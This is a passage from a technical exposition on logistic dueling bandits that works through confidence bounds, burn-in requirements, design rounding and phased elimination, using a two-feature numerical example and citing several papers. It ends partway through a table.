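Suppose the learner runs 400 duels in the first phase of the example, split evenly between the two diagonal pairs as in the optimal design. In the first 200, (1,1) beats (0,0) 160 times, compared with about 154 expected under the true weights. In the other 200, (1,0) beats (0,1) 112 times, compared with about 120 expected. There are as many pairs as features, so the fit can match both win rates exactly. Starting from 0, Newton's method moves the fitted utility difference between (1,1) and (0,0) to 1.2, then 1.377, then 1.386, which is log(160/40). The difference between (1,0) and (0,1) converges to log(112/88) ≈ 0.241. Solving ŵ₁ + ŵ₂ = 1.386 and ŵ₁ − ŵ₂ = 0.241 gives ŵ ≈ (0.814,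 0.573).

| Option | True utility | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.4 | 0.573 |
| (1,0) | 0.8 | 0.814 |
| (1,1) | 1.2 | 1.386 |

The order is right, but the two middle options look much closer than they are. When a design has more pairs than features, the fit generally cannot match every pair's win rate, so it is a compromise among them.

### When the answers separate perfectly

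With a single pair, the likelihood has no maximum if the same item wins every duel. With several pairs, the condition depends on all the duels together. Suppose some direction v has v·(winner − loser) ≥ 0 in every duel, where winner and loser are the items' feature vectors. Moving w along v then never makes any observed answer less likely and makes at least one more likely, so the likelihood keeps rising and never reaches a maximum. If there is no such direction, a finite maximum exists. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) states the condition geometrically: the origin must lie in the interior of the convex hull of the signed data, which for duels are the winner-minus-loser vectors.

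Some duels may be ties in the direction v. Suppose (1,1) had beaten (0,0) in all 200 duels while the other pair still split 112 to 88. Then v = (1,1) gives a positive number for every duel of the first pair and zero for every duel of the second. The fitted sum ŵ₁ + ŵ₂ diverges to infinity, although the data still determine ŵ₁ − ŵ₂. *On functional logistic regression* (2018) calls this case quasi-complete separation and credits the full analysis to Albert and Anderson in 1984, and earlier work to Silvapulle and to Gourieroux and Monfort.

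Separation is mainly a danger in small samples. With ten duels on each diagonal pair, the chance that at least one pair has a one-sided record is about 8%. With fifty duels per pair, it is about two in a million. These figures apply when the utility differences are modest.

Statisticians have several remedies for separation. *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples* (2023) mentions Bayesian methods and penalised likelihoods, but restricts the estimate to a ball of finite radius, which it describes as the least intrusive change. In the example, the known bound ‖w\*‖ ≤ 1 gives such a ball. However, the proof below starts from the gradient equation, and each remedy interferes with it. A penalty adds a term to the equation, and a maximum on the edge of the ball may not satisfy it. Jun and colleagues say that a penalised version of their confidence bound could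 remove the need for a minimum amount of data, but would add a factor of √d to the width. The analyses of phased elimination instead require enough duels to make separation very unlikely.

### Writing the error as noise

The argument comes from *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017), which gives the proof for a family of models that includes logistic regression. Saha and Asi adapted it to duels, adding terms for the noise that protects privacy. The version below omits those terms.

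Number the duels of the phase t = 1, …, N, and suppose the learner chose all the difference vectors z_t before it saw any answer. Write each answer as its probability plus noise:

o_t = σ(w\*·z_t) + ν_t.

If the first option wins with probability p, then ν_t is 1 − p with probability p and −p otherwise. Its mean is zero and its two values are exactly 1 apart. Substituting this into the gradient equation and moving the noise to one side gives

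Σ (σ(ŵ·z_t) − σ(w\*·z_t)) z_t = Σ ν_t z_t.

Call the right-hand side S, the summed noise. The left-hand side contains the error ŵ − w\*, but inside the logistic function. To extract it, let a_t be the slope of the straight line that joins the two points of the logistic curve at w\*·z_t and ŵ·z_t. Then σ(ŵ·z_t) − σ(w\*·z_t) = a_t z_t·(ŵ − w\*), and the equation becomes

(Σ a_t z_t z_tᵀ)(ŵ − w\*) = S.

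The slopes a_t depend on ŵ and therefore on the answers. The proof compares them with the slopes at the true weights, which do not. Let

H = Σ σ'(w\*·z_t) z_t z_tᵀ and E = Σ (a_t − σ'(w\*·z_t)) z_t z_tᵀ.

H is the Fisher matrix. E collects the errors from using the wrong slopes, and it shrinks as ŵ approaches w\*. All the a_t are positive, so H + E has an inverse whenever V does, and

ŵ − w\* = (H + E)⁻¹ S.

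This equation is exact. Li and colleagues, like Saha and Asi, write the slopes as σ' at a single weight vector between ŵ and w\*, but in more than one dimension, the same vector may not work for every duel. Jun and colleagues use the line slopes a_t, which avoid this problem and leave the rest of the proof unchanged.

The next step is the matrix identity (H + E)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹E(H + E)⁻¹, which one can check by multiplying both sides on the right by H + E. It splits the error in the direction z into two terms:

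z·(ŵ − w\*) = zᵀH⁻¹S − zᵀH⁻¹E(H + E)⁻¹S.

The leading term zᵀH⁻¹S is linear in the noise and equals the change in z·w that one Newton step would make from the true weights. The remainder is the correction from all further steps. For (1,1) against (0,0) in the example, Newton's method happened to reach the true difference, 1.2, after its first step. The next step, to 1.377, is therefore the leading term, 0.177, and later steps add the remainder, 0.009. For (1,0) against (0,1), the leading term is −0.161 and the remainder is 0.002.

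### Bounding the leading term

Written out, the leading term is

zᵀH⁻¹S = Σ c_t ν_t, with c_t = zᵀH⁻¹z_t.

The numbers c_t depend on the difference vectors and the true weights. The learner doesn't know them, but the answers have no influence on them. The leading term is therefore a fixed combination of independent noises with mean zero, each confined to an interval of length 1. Hoeffding's inequality applies to precisely such sums:

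P(|Σ c_t ν_t| ≥ s) ≤ 2 exp(−2s² / Σ c_t²).

What remains is to bound Σ c_t² by something the learner can compute. Since V = Σ z_t z_tᵀ,

Σ c_t² = zᵀH⁻¹VH⁻¹z.

Every slope in H is at least κ, so H ≥ κV, in the sense that H − κV has no negative eigenvalues. The proof uses this twice. Replacing V in the middle by the larger H/κ gives zᵀH⁻¹VH⁻¹z ≤ zᵀH⁻¹z/κ. Inverting reverses the order, so H⁻¹ ≤ V⁻¹/κ, and therefore

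Σ c_t² ≤ zᵀV⁻¹z/κ² = ‖z‖²/κ², with the norm taken for V⁻¹.

Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to a failure probability δ' and solving for s gives the width. With probability at least 1 − δ',

|zᵀH⁻¹S| ≤ (‖z‖ in the V⁻¹ norm / κ) · √(log(2/δ')/2).

In the example, V is 400 times the identity matrix, so the norm is √(2/400) ≈ 0.071 for a diagonal difference and 0.05 for a short one. The square root in the bound is 1.36 for δ' = 0.05, so with κ ≈ 0.157 the width is 0.61 for diagonal differences and 0.43 for short ones. Both widths are well above the errors in the table.

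For (1,1) against (0,0), the usual large-sample 95% interval would have a half-width of 0.33, so the proven width is nearly twice as large. The extra width comes from three conservative steps in the proof, whose factors multiply. Hoeffding's inequality allows for heavier tails than a normal distribution has, which widens the interval by a factor of 1.39. It also treats every answer as if it had the largest possible variance, 0.25, when the true variance is 0.178, which widens the interval by a factor of 1.19. Replacing the true slope of 0.178 with κ widens it by another factor of 1.13.

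The losses are small here because all the slopes are similar, but they become large when κ is small. The standard error of a difference is at most ‖z‖/√κ, but the width is proportional to ‖z‖/κ, so even for the pair with the flattest slope the bound is too wide by a factor of order 1/√κ. A sharper proof avoids this factor by keeping H in the final bound.

### Why the remainder needs a burn-in

Hoeffding's inequality cannot handle the remainder, because E depends on the same answers as S. The proof bounds the sizes of E and S separately and multiplies them:

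|remainder| ≤ (2q/κ) · ‖z‖ · ‖S‖, with both norms taken for V⁻¹.

Here q is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H^(−1/2) E H^(−1/2), which measures the size of E relative to H. The inequality holds if q ≤ 1/2.

Start with ‖S‖. Its mean square is trace(V⁻¹H), which is at most d/4 because no slope exceeds 1/4. The summed noise thus has a typical size of up to √d/2, since it has d directions in which to vary. To turn this into a bound that holds with high probability, Li and colleagues note that ‖S‖ is the largest value of a·V^(−1/2)S over all vectors a of length at most 1. There are infinitely many such vectors, so they pick a finite set, called a net, that has a member within distance 1/2 of every one of them. At most 6^d members are enough. Moving from any a to its nearest member changes a·V^(−1/2)S by at most half of ‖S‖, so ‖S‖ is at most twice the largest value on the net. Hoeffding's inequality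 bounds the value for each member, and adding up 6^d failure probabilities gives

‖S‖ ≤ 2√(d + log(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

Next comes the distance from ŵ to w\*. Let r = w − w\*. In the direction r, the log-likelihood at w changes at the rate

r·S − Σ (σ(w·z_t) − σ(w\*·z_t)) r·z_t.

The first term is at most ‖S‖ times ‖r‖ in the V norm. The sum is at least κ times the square of that norm, because each logistic difference is at least κ times the corresponding difference in utility. Once κ‖r‖ in the V norm exceeds ‖S‖, the log-likelihood is falling, and since it is concave, its maximum must lie closer to w\*. The V norm of r is at least √λ_min times the ordinary length of r, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of V and measures the information in the least-explored direction. It follows that

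‖ŵ − w\*‖ ≤ ‖S‖ / (κ√λ_min),

provided the right-hand side is below 1. The argument also shows that a finite maximum exists, so whenever ‖S‖ is within its bound and λ_min is large enough, the answers cannot separate. For this step, κ has to cover every weight vector within distance 1 of w\*, and not just w\* itself. That is the reason for the cautious definition of κ in Saha and Asi's analysis.

The distance limits E. Between w\*·z_t and ŵ·z_t the slope of the logistic curve changes by at most M|z_t·(ŵ − w\*)|, where M bounds the second derivative of σ. For difference vectors of length at most 1, this gives q ≤ M‖ŵ − w\*‖/κ. Li and colleagues use M = 1/4. Putting the pieces together,

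|remainder| ≤ (2/κ³) · (d + log(1/δ))/√λ_min · ‖z‖.

The difference between two options of length 1 can have length 2, which would double q, but Saha and Asi quote the inequality without the doubling. The omission is harmless because the second derivative of σ never exceeds 0.097 in absolute value, and twice that is still below 1/4.

Compared with the width of the leading term, the remainder has two more factors of 1/κ. It also grows with d, because E and S each contribute a √d. The only thing that can offset them is √λ_min, so λ_min has to grow like d²/κ⁴. The condition of Li and colleagues, with the constants for duels, is

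λ_min ≥ (8/κ⁴)(d² + log(1/δ)).

This burn-in makes the remainder at most about as large as the leading term. For any δ below about 0.02, the full bound is then (1.5/κ)√(log(1/δ))‖z‖. Its failure probability is 3δ, with 2δ from the leading term and δ from the bound on ‖S‖. Saha and Asi use 4 instead of 1.5 and log(T/δ) instead of log(1/δ), which gives a safe but wider bound.

The bound is not proved without the burn-in condition, but the condition is far stricter than the example appears to need. At 400 duels and δ = 0.05, the formula for the remainder gives about 9 for a diagonal pair, a thousand times the actual 0.009, and q ≤ 1/2 is not yet guaranteed. Satisfying the condition would take tens of thousands of duels, mostly because the proof assumes the flattest slope in every duel and the worst alignment of E with S.

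### Why each phase uses only its own answers

The Hoeffding step requires the learner to choose every z_t in the phase before any of the phase's answers arrive, so that the queries are independent of the noise. This independence fails if later queries depend on earlier answers. Suppose two options are evenly matched, and a learner holds one duel between them, stops if the first option wins, and holds one more if it loses. The first option's recorded win rate is 1 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 0 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 0.625 instead of 0.5. Anyone who sees that the learner held just one duel can infer that the first option won it, so the noise no longer has mean zero given the list of queries.

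In phased elimination, earlier answers influence later queries because they determine which options remain. But once the active set is fixed, the new phase's answers are independent of the earlier queries and answers. As long as the learner fits the weights to these new answers alone, the fixed-design proof applies to each phase separately. Saha and Asi stress that their algorithm uses a phase's data only for elimination. It even runs new burn-in duels in every phase.

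The final fit ignores the answers from earlier phases, which make up about a quarter of the total, leaving aside burn-in and logarithmic factors. Each phase needs about four times as many duels as the one before, so all the earlier phases together need about a third as many as the last. Jun and colleagues tested the effect of discarding answers in simulations that used weights fitted to real comparisons of shoes. One version of their algorithm kept all its data and skipped the extra duels that keep the bound valid in each round. To find the most comfortable shoe, this version needed 3.3 million simulated comparisons, while the version covered by the theory needed 4.6 million. On the other three attributes, the two versions needed the same number. Because the versions differed in two ways, the reduction for comfort can't be attributed to reusing data alone.

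The alternative to fresh data is a bound that remains valid when queries depend on earlier answers. The simplest one applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the error:

|z·(ŵ − w\*)| ≤ ‖z‖ in the V⁻¹ norm × ‖ŵ − w\*‖ in the V norm.

The second factor is at most ‖S‖/κ. For adaptive queries, Li and colleagues bound ‖S‖ with results on martingales, which are sums whose next term has mean zero whatever has happened so far. Once λ_min reaches 1, they obtain

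‖S‖ ≤ √((d/2) log(1 + 2t/d) + log(1/δ))

for all numbers of duels t at once. The inequality then covers every direction z simultaneously, including directions picked after seeing the answers. But the width now grows with √d, because it allows the noise to line up with z in the worst possible way. A fixed design rules this out for any particular z, since the noise is as likely to point in one direction as in its opposite and has no reason to favour z.

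Better proofs cannot entirely remove the dependence on d. *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023) considers linear regression with normal noise. If the data points are fixed in advance, the error in one coefficient, measured relative to its own uncertainty, does not depend on the number of other coefficients. No estimator can achieve this if the data points may be chosen adaptively in an arbitrary way. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) proves a lower bound for adaptive data by building a selection rule, one query at a time, that makes estimation hard. These results concern the worst selection rules. A particular algorithm may choose queries that make estimation much less difficult, but relying on the narrower bound requires a proof that it does.

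### The error in SupCB-GLM

Li and colleagues designed one of their algorithms, SupCB-GLM, to avoid this danger. The algorithm solves a related problem in which a new set of actions arrives in each of T rounds. It sorts the rounds into about log₂ T buckets, one for each level of accuracy. Each round starts at the coarsest level. If the estimate for some action is too uncertain for that level, the algorithm tries that action and adds the round to that level's bucket. Otherwise it drops the actions that look clearly worse and moves to the next level. Whether a round enters a bucket depends on answers in the coarser buckets and on the widths, which depend only on feature vectors. Li and colleagues concluded that the answers within a bucket are independent given the queries, and applied their fixed-design bound.

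Jun and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The independence claim holds for each bucket by itself but not for the data that the algorithm fits. To satisfy the burn-in condition, the algorithm begins with about √(dT) rounds of random choices, and it adds these rounds to the data of every bucket. The burn-in answers therefore help to decide which actions survive the coarsest level, and hence which feature vectors enter the next bucket. The algorithm then fits that level's weights to the data in this bucket together with the same burn-in answers. Given the queries, the probability that a burn-in answer is yes need no longer be σ(w\*·x), so its noise may have a nonzero mean, as in the example with the early stop.

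This invalidates the proof of the regret bound but does not show that the algorithm performs badly, and Jun and colleagues give no example in which it does. Their new algorithm, SupLogistic, fixes the problem by dividing the burn-in rounds among the buckets so that no two buckets share an answer. It uses one more bucket only to compute the widths, which in this version depend on estimated weights. With 20 features and a million rounds, there are about 4,470 burn-in rounds and 20 buckets, so each bucket gets around 220.

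The same mistake is easy to make in phased elimination. To save effort, a learner might run its burn-in duels only in the first phase and add them to the data of each later phase. The bound would then no longer follow, because those answers would have helped to choose the active set. Old answers may safely guide the choice of new queries, as they do in Jun and colleagues' algorithm, as long as they don't also enter the new fit.

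### All pairs and all phases at once

The Hoeffding bound covers one difference vector in one phase, but the algorithm relies on many such bounds holding at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. The learner therefore divides the permitted failure probability δ among all the bounds it uses.

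The number of phases is not known in advance, so the learner cannot divide δ evenly among them. One solution is to give phase ℓ the share δ/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)). These shares, δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, add up to at most δ however many phases there are. Jun and colleagues instead use shares proportional to 1/ℓ². Saha and Asi know the total number of duels T, which limits the number of phases to about log T, so they can divide δ evenly. Within a phase, the learner divides that phase's share again among the differences. The event that bounds ‖S‖ needs only one portion because it bounds the remainder for every z at once.

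In the first phase of the example, the six pairs have four distinct difference vectors, so each vector gets δ' = 0.05/(2 × 4) = 0.00625. The factor √(log(2/δ')/2) rises from 1.36 to 1.70, and the width for a diagonal pair rises from 0.61 to 0.76. The learner needs about 56% more duels to bring the width back to 0.61. The factor grows slowly with the number of vectors because δ' appears inside a logarithm. For all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 options, in a single phase with δ = 0.05, the factor is 2.90.

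The learner needs bounds on only the K − 1 differences that include the best option x\*. Keeping x\* in the active set requires only that no rival's fitted advantage over it is too large, and removing a poor option y requires only an accurate estimate of the difference between x\* and y. The union bound can be taken over these K − 1 differences even though the learner does not know which option is x\*, because x\* is fixed. With 1,000 options, the factor falls from 2.90 to 2.30, which saves more than a third of the duels. Bounds on the remaining pairs are needed only if the goal is to estimate the utility differences themselves.

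Measuring every option against one arbitrary reference option would also take only K − 1 bounds, but two errors would then combine, as in the baseline design. The effective factor would be 4.60, which is worse than the factor from bounding all the pairs directly.

Saha and Asi apply their bound to the utility of each option x and assume that the norm of x is at most the largest norm among the differences. This holds if the zero vector is one of the options being compared, since x is then itself a difference, but it can fail otherwise. For example, if the learner duels only the last two options, (1,0) and (1,1), the confidence width is finite for the difference between their utilities but not for either utility alone.

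### Infinitely many options

With infinitely many options, such as all points in a region of feature space, there are too many differences for a union bound. Saha and Asi first replace the region with a finite net, a set of options with at least one within distance 1/T of each original option. When ‖w\*‖ ≤ 1, options that close differ in utility by at most 1/T, so the replacement adds only a constant to the cumulative regret over T duels. If all the options have length at most 1, a net of at most (3T)^d + d options is enough.

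The bound on ‖S‖ used a much coarser net, with a spacing of 1/2 and a size that did not depend on T. That was enough because rounding a vector to the net caused an error of at most ‖S‖/2, which at most doubled the bound. Replacing an option, however, loses utility in every duel, so the net must be fine to keep the total loss small.

The logarithm of the net's size is about d log(3T), so its square root brings back the factor √d that the fixed design had removed. With 20 features, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the factors that multiply ‖z‖/κ are:

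| What the bound covers | Factor |
|---|---|
| One pair, fixed design | 1.36 |
| All pairs among 1,000 options, fixed design | 2.90 |
| Every option in the net, fixed design | 10.2 |
| Every direction, adaptive queries allowed | 8.5 |

The fixed-design rows omit the remainder, which shrinks as λ_min grows. For 1,000 options, the fixed design then needs between an eighth and a ninth of the duels that the adaptive bound requires. It keeps an advantage up to about 10³⁰ options. For a continuous region the advantage disappears, and a learner could choose each query based on all earlier answers without widening its bound.

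The net is also too large to store or to check one by one for elimination, since with these numbers it could have about 10⁸⁹ members. A real system with a continuous space of options would need another way to describe the active set, or would start from a finite list of candidates.

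## Setting the number of comparisons for each pair

The confidence bound gives the accuracy of a fitted difference after a known set of duels. To plan a phase, the learner fixes the error at ξ and solves the bound for the number of duels.

### From a width to a count

Let d_ℓ be the number of dimensions that the differences between the active options span in phase ℓ. After n duels in the proportions of an optimal design, no difference has a squared norm above d_ℓ/n. The leading term of the error is then at most

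(1/κ) · √(d_ℓ/n) · √(log(2/δ')/2)

for any one difference, with probability at least 1 − δ'. Setting this equal to ξ and solving for n gives

n = d_ℓ · log(2/δ') / (2κ²ξ²).

The pair with difference vector z receives n·λ(z) of these duels. If the learner stopped the design calculation early, the value g(λ) replaces d_ℓ.

Halving ξ quadruples the count. Reducing δ' has a much smaller effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. In the first phase of the example, making the failure probability ten times smaller adds 37% to the number of duels. The factor 1/κ², which is about 40 here, increases the count the most. If people could report utility differences directly, with noise confined to an interval of length 1, the same calculation without κ would give 25 duels for the first phase, compared with 998 when they only report choices.

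Saha and Asi use a formula of the same form with much larger constants. Without the term added for privacy, their total is 64·d·log(T/δ)/(κ²ξ²), where T is the total number of duels available. With T = 100,000 and κ = 0.157, this is about 300,000 duels for the first phase of the example, or 300 times as many. The privacy term grows only as 1/ξ, so it matters less in later phases, but it grows as the fifth power of the number of features.

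### Sharing the failure probability

The learner allots phase ℓ a failure probability of δ/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)) and divides it equally among the six pairs, so δ' = 0.05/(6ℓ(ℓ + 1)) for each pair. The table shows the slowest run the bounds allow, in which the learner eliminates (0,0) after phase 1 and (0,1) after phase 2.

| Phase | ξ | Active options | d_ℓ | δ' | Duels | Duels for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
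| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 0.0042 | 998 | 499 on each diagonal |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3 | 2 | 0.0014 | 4,702 | 1,568 on each of three pairs |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2 | 1 | 0.0007 | 10,299 | all on (1,1) v (1,0) |

Dividing by six in every phase is simple but slightly wasteful. Each fit uses only the answers from its own phase, so the learner can divide that phase's share among just the surviving pairs. This reduces phase 2 to about 4,250 duels and phase 3 to about 8,000.

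Jun and colleagues divide δ into smaller shares. Their bound for one difference relies on similar bounds for every pair that the learner duels, so their logarithm contains roughly the square of the number of pairs. With 1,000 options and all pairs permitted, the logarithm in the first phase is about 30, compared with 17.5 in the formula above. They also give phase ℓ a share proportional to 1/ℓ² and state a total failure probability of 3δ. But the numbers 1/ℓ² add up to 1.64, so the total is nearer 4.3δ. Shares of 1/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)) would give exactly 3δ, and a user of the original schedule can keep the total at 3δ by starting from a slightly smaller δ.

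### Rounding to whole duels

In phase 2, the formula gives each of the three pairs 1,567.1 duels. The obvious remedy is to round each number up. Extra duels never increase any norm, and the cost is at most one duel for each pair that the design uses. An optimal design needs no more than d(d + 1)/2 pairs, so rounding costs at most 3 duels in the example and 210 with 20 features. With 1,000 options, 20 features and κ = 0.157, the first phase needs about 28,300 duels, so the extra 210 add less than 1%. (The formula that Saha and Asi print rounds the total up before multiplying by the shares, which can still leave fractions. Their bound on the length of a phase allows d² extra duels, which suggests that they meant to round each pair's number.)

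Rounding up can make a phase much longer than planned when a design spreads tiny shares over very many pairs. Frank–Wolfe without away steps produces such designs when it starts from equal shares. With 1,000 options, all 499,500 pairs would keep a positive share and get at least one duel each, making the phase nearly 18 times as long as planned. Rounding down can delete pairs that together provide much of the information.

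*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* warns against both. It also warns against drawing pairs at random in the proportions λ, because the largest uncertainty in the resulting sample can differ a good deal from the planned one. The paper recommends an efficient rounding procedure, which takes a design and a total N and returns whole numbers that add up to N and keep the largest ‖z‖² within a factor 1 + ε of the ideal, provided N is at least a minimum r(ε).

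The paper's experiments use the version from Pukelsheim's textbook on optimal design. For a design that uses p pairs, it works as follows.

1. Give each pair (N − p/2)·λ(z) duels, rounded up.
2. If the total is below N, add a duel to the pair with the fewest duels relative to its share. Repeat until the total is N.
3. If the total is above N, take a duel from the pair that would still have the most relative to its share after losing one. Repeat until the total is N.

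For phase 2, N is 4,702 and p is 3, so step 1 gives each pair 1,567 duels. This totals 4,701 duels, so step 2 adds one more.

The textbook procedure uses at least 2p/ε duels, where p is the number of pairs. With 210 pairs and the paper's default of ε = 1/10, this minimum is 4,200 duels. Another procedure uses at least 180d/ε² duels, where d is the number of features. Its minimum does not depend on the number of pairs, but with 20 features and the same ε it is 360,000 duels, and it falls below the textbook procedure's minimum only at around 1,800 features.

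To allow for the factor 1 + ε, the learner also has to lengthen every phase by that factor. In the 20-feature problem, ε = 1/10 adds about 2,800 duels, whereas reducing the design to 210 pairs and rounding up adds at most 210. Rounding up is therefore better once the design is small. With either method, the learner can compute the largest norm from the whole-number counts before collecting any answers, and add a few duels if the norm is too large.

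### How burn-in can swamp the count

So far, the number of comparisons for each pair controls only the leading term of the error. Controlling the remainder requires a burn-in, which under the older analysis takes far more comparisons than the rest of the phase.

Saha and Asi require

λ_min(V) ≥ (8/κ⁴)(d² + log(T/δ)).

In the first phase of the example, the two diagonal pairs make V equal to n times the identity, so λ_min(V) is n. With T = 100,000, the bracket is 18.5 and 8/κ⁴ is about 13,060. Their product is about 242,000 duels, more than twice the total number available.

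The figure of 242,000 duels understates what the older condition requires, because it uses κ = 0.157. The proof needs a more cautious κ of about 0.053, which raises the requirement to 19 million duels. Some of the excess comes from loose constants. The constant 8 is Li and colleagues' 512M²s², where M = 1/4 bounds the second derivative of the logistic function and s = 1/2 measures the noise. Replacing M with the true maximum of 0.096, and allowing for difference vectors of length √2, would reduce 242,000 to about 72,000.

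In each phase, the algorithm draws new burn-in pairs at random from the design for the full set of options. With a safety margin, it uses about 2d times the number above, or 967,000 duels in the example. Drawing from the full set at least keeps all directions covered. With only the three survivors of phase 1, in equal shares, λ_min(V) would be n/3 and the requirement would be 725,000 duels.

The burn-in does not depend on ξ, so the ordinary count exceeds it once the target error is small enough. With the first phase's design and κ = 0.157, this first happens in phase 5, where ξ = 1/32, but the example ends by phase 3.

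Jun and colleagues have a much milder condition, because it uses the Fisher matrix H, and so the slopes of the pairs that the learner actually duels. Let m be the number of distinct difference vectors among the duels, and let

γ = d + log(6(2 + m)/δ').

Their theorem requires ‖z‖² ≤ 1/γ in the H⁻¹ norm for every z that the learner duels. In the first phase of the example, m = 2 and γ ≈ 10.7. The learner does not know H, but H ≥ κV, so ‖z‖² is at most 2/(nκ), and the condition holds after 136 duels.

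The proof of the theorem needs more than that. One of its lemmas assumes that the norm is at most 0.17/√γ, but the statement of the theorem omits the constant 0.17. Because the constant enters squared, including it multiplies the required number of duels by about 35, to roughly 4,690. Reducing the width in the theorem to 1/2 takes nearly the same number, about 4,710, where the width is 3.5 times the norm of z times √log(2(2 + m)/δ').

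| Requirement in phase 1 | Duels |
|---|---|
| Leading term at most 1/2 | 998 |
| Burn-in of Saha and Asi, κ = 0.157 | 242,000 |
| Burn-in of Saha and Asi, κ = 0.053 | 19 million |
| Burn-in of Jun and colleagues, as stated | 136 |
| Burn-in of Jun and colleagues, as their proof needs it | 4,690 |
| Full width of Jun and colleagues at most 1/2 | 4,710 |

The 998 duels are therefore not enough for a guarantee, since neither analysis controls the remainder at that point. The smallest number in the table with a complete proof is about 4,700. The newer width requires a number of duels that grows as 1/κ, compared with 1/κ² for the Hoeffding width, but its constants are larger. Burn-in aside, the newer width needs fewer duels only when κ is below about 0.033, which corresponds to utility differences above 3.3.

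Burn-in can dominate under the newer analysis too. The algorithm of Jun and colleagues begins with

3(1 + ε) · d · γ · log(2P(2 + P)/δ) / κ

duels, where P is the number of pairs it may use and γ is computed with P in place of m and δ in place of δ'. With ε = 1/10, this is about 2,800 duels in the example, which is still too few for the proof. With 1,000 options and 20 features, the extra logarithm more than makes up for the missing constant, but the burn-in comes to about 476,000 duels. The leading-term count for that phase was 28,300.

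Their simulations with shoes show the same effect. For the attributes "pointy" and "sporty", the gaps were large enough that every method stopped as soon as the burn-in ended, after 238,000 and 229,000 simulated comparisons respectively. A baseline that never adapted its design therefore did exactly as well as the adaptive algorithms. The real dataset behind the simulations contains only several thousand human answers.

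### Choosing κ in practice

Someone planning a study does not know κ. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (Mason, Jun and Jain, 2022) describes reducing the dependence on this constant as the main challenge of logistic bandits. Jun and colleagues assume that the learner has an upper bound on 1/κ, which amounts to a bound on the length of w\*.

Such a bound is easier to judge as a win probability. If the better option in the most lopsided pair wins with probability p, then κ = p(1 − p). The example's 0.157 assumes that no option beats another more than about 80% of the time. Allowing for 95% would require a κ of 0.0475, and the first phase would grow from 998 duels to about 10,900. A smaller κ requires many more duels, but a κ that is too large makes the guarantee invalid.

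A pilot study can replace some of the guesswork. If (1,1) beats (0,0) in 160 of 200 pilot duels, a one-sided 99.5% upper limit on its win probability is about 0.86, which gives a slope of about 0.12. The planner should also check other pairs that might be lopsided, subtract the pilot's failure probability from δ, and leave the pilot answers out of later fits.

Phased elimination also yields better values of κ as it proceeds. Two options can both survive a phase only if their fitted utilities differ by at most ξ, so when the phase's bounds hold, their true utilities differ by at most 2ξ. Surviving options therefore differ by at most 1 after phase 1 and 1/2 after phase 2, which gives slopes of at least 0.197 and 0.235. If the learner duels only survivors and uses these values in the leading-term formula, phase 2 falls from about 4,700 duels to 3,010, and phase 3 from about 10,300 to 4,620.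 This adds no failure probability, because the union bound already covers the earlier phases. In late phases the slope approaches its maximum of 0.25 regardless of the initial guess, though that guess still matters for the early phases and the burn-in.

### When the constants are too large

A few hundred answers seem to be enough to meet the condition, so few people would collect 242,000. Li and colleagues list the burn-in length and a multiplier for the confidence width as tuning parameters of their simpler algorithm, UCB-GLM. Their theorem gives the burn-in length only up to an unspecified constant, so the user has to choose a value.

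Jun and colleagues have found no case where the squared norm in their condition must be smaller than order 1/d, and they call the best possible burn-in condition an open problem. If a bound of order 1/d is enough and the constant is 1, the first phase of the example needs only 25 duels. With so few duels, there is still about a 4% chance that one pair's duels all go the same way and the fit diverges, so 100 is a more sensible minimum.

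Once the sample is past that minimum, an ordinary large-sample calculation gives a more realistic count. The standard error of any difference is at most √(d_ℓ/(nκ)), so the learner needs about

n = d_ℓ · c² / (κξ²)

duels, where c is the number of standard errors that a normal variable exceeds, in either direction, with probability δ'. For phase 1, c is 2.87 and the count is about 420. Phases 2 and 3 need about 2,080 and 4,680. These numbers keep the same κ and the same division of δ as before, and they are less than half of the leading-term counts. They rest on a normal approximation that no theorem guarantees at these sample sizes, and the approximation is least reliable in the tails, where a small δ' puts the threshold.

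The planner can check the counts by simulation. This involves drawing many weight vectors from the disc ‖w‖ ≤ 1, generating answers from the Bradley–Terry model, and running the whole procedure thousands of times for each vector. If the procedure returns the wrong option too often for some vector, the planner increases all the counts by a common factor and repeats the simulation. When the goal is to find the single best option, the simulation should include weight vectors that leave the top two options close together. Otherwise it will mostly test easy cases, where even very short phases give the right answer.

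## Removing options and adding up the phases

Once a phase's duels are over, the learner fits ŵ to the answers and decides which options to drop. It removes an active option x if some other active option y has

ŵ·(y − x) > ξ,

that is, if the fitted lead of y over x exceeds the phase's target error. The option with the highest fitted utility has the largest lead over x, so the learner only needs to compare x with that one.

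### Why the rule is safe

The confidence bounds and the union bound imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated difference between x\* and another active option is within ξ of the truth in every phase. When this holds, the rule has two useful properties.

The best option, x\*, stays active in every phase. It is active in the first phase, and no option y has a higher true utility, so w\*·(y − x\*) ≤ 0. In each phase, the estimate of this difference exceeds the true value by at most ξ, so ŵ·(y − x\*) ≤ ξ and the rule keeps x\*.

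Every survivor has a gap of at most 2ξ. If x survives, the fitted lead of x\* over x is at most ξ, because x\* was also active and would otherwise have eliminated it. The true lead is at most ξ larger, so

Δ = w\*·(x\* − x) ≤ ŵ·(x\* − x) + ξ ≤ 2ξ.

The algorithm therefore removes an option with gap Δ by the end of the first phase in which 2ξ < Δ, or earlier if the option's fitted utility is low enough.

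In the example, the gaps are 1.2 for (0,0), 0.8 for (0,1) and 0.4 for the runner-up (1,0). Phase 1 has 2ξ = 1 and must remove (0,0), phase 2 has 2ξ = 0.5 and must remove (0,1), and phase 3 has 2ξ = 0.25 and must remove (1,0). The table uses the numbers of duels from the previous section and measures the regret of each duel by the average gap of its two options.

| Phase | ξ | Removed at the latest | Duels | Regret per duel | Regret in the phase |
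|---|---|---|---|---|---|
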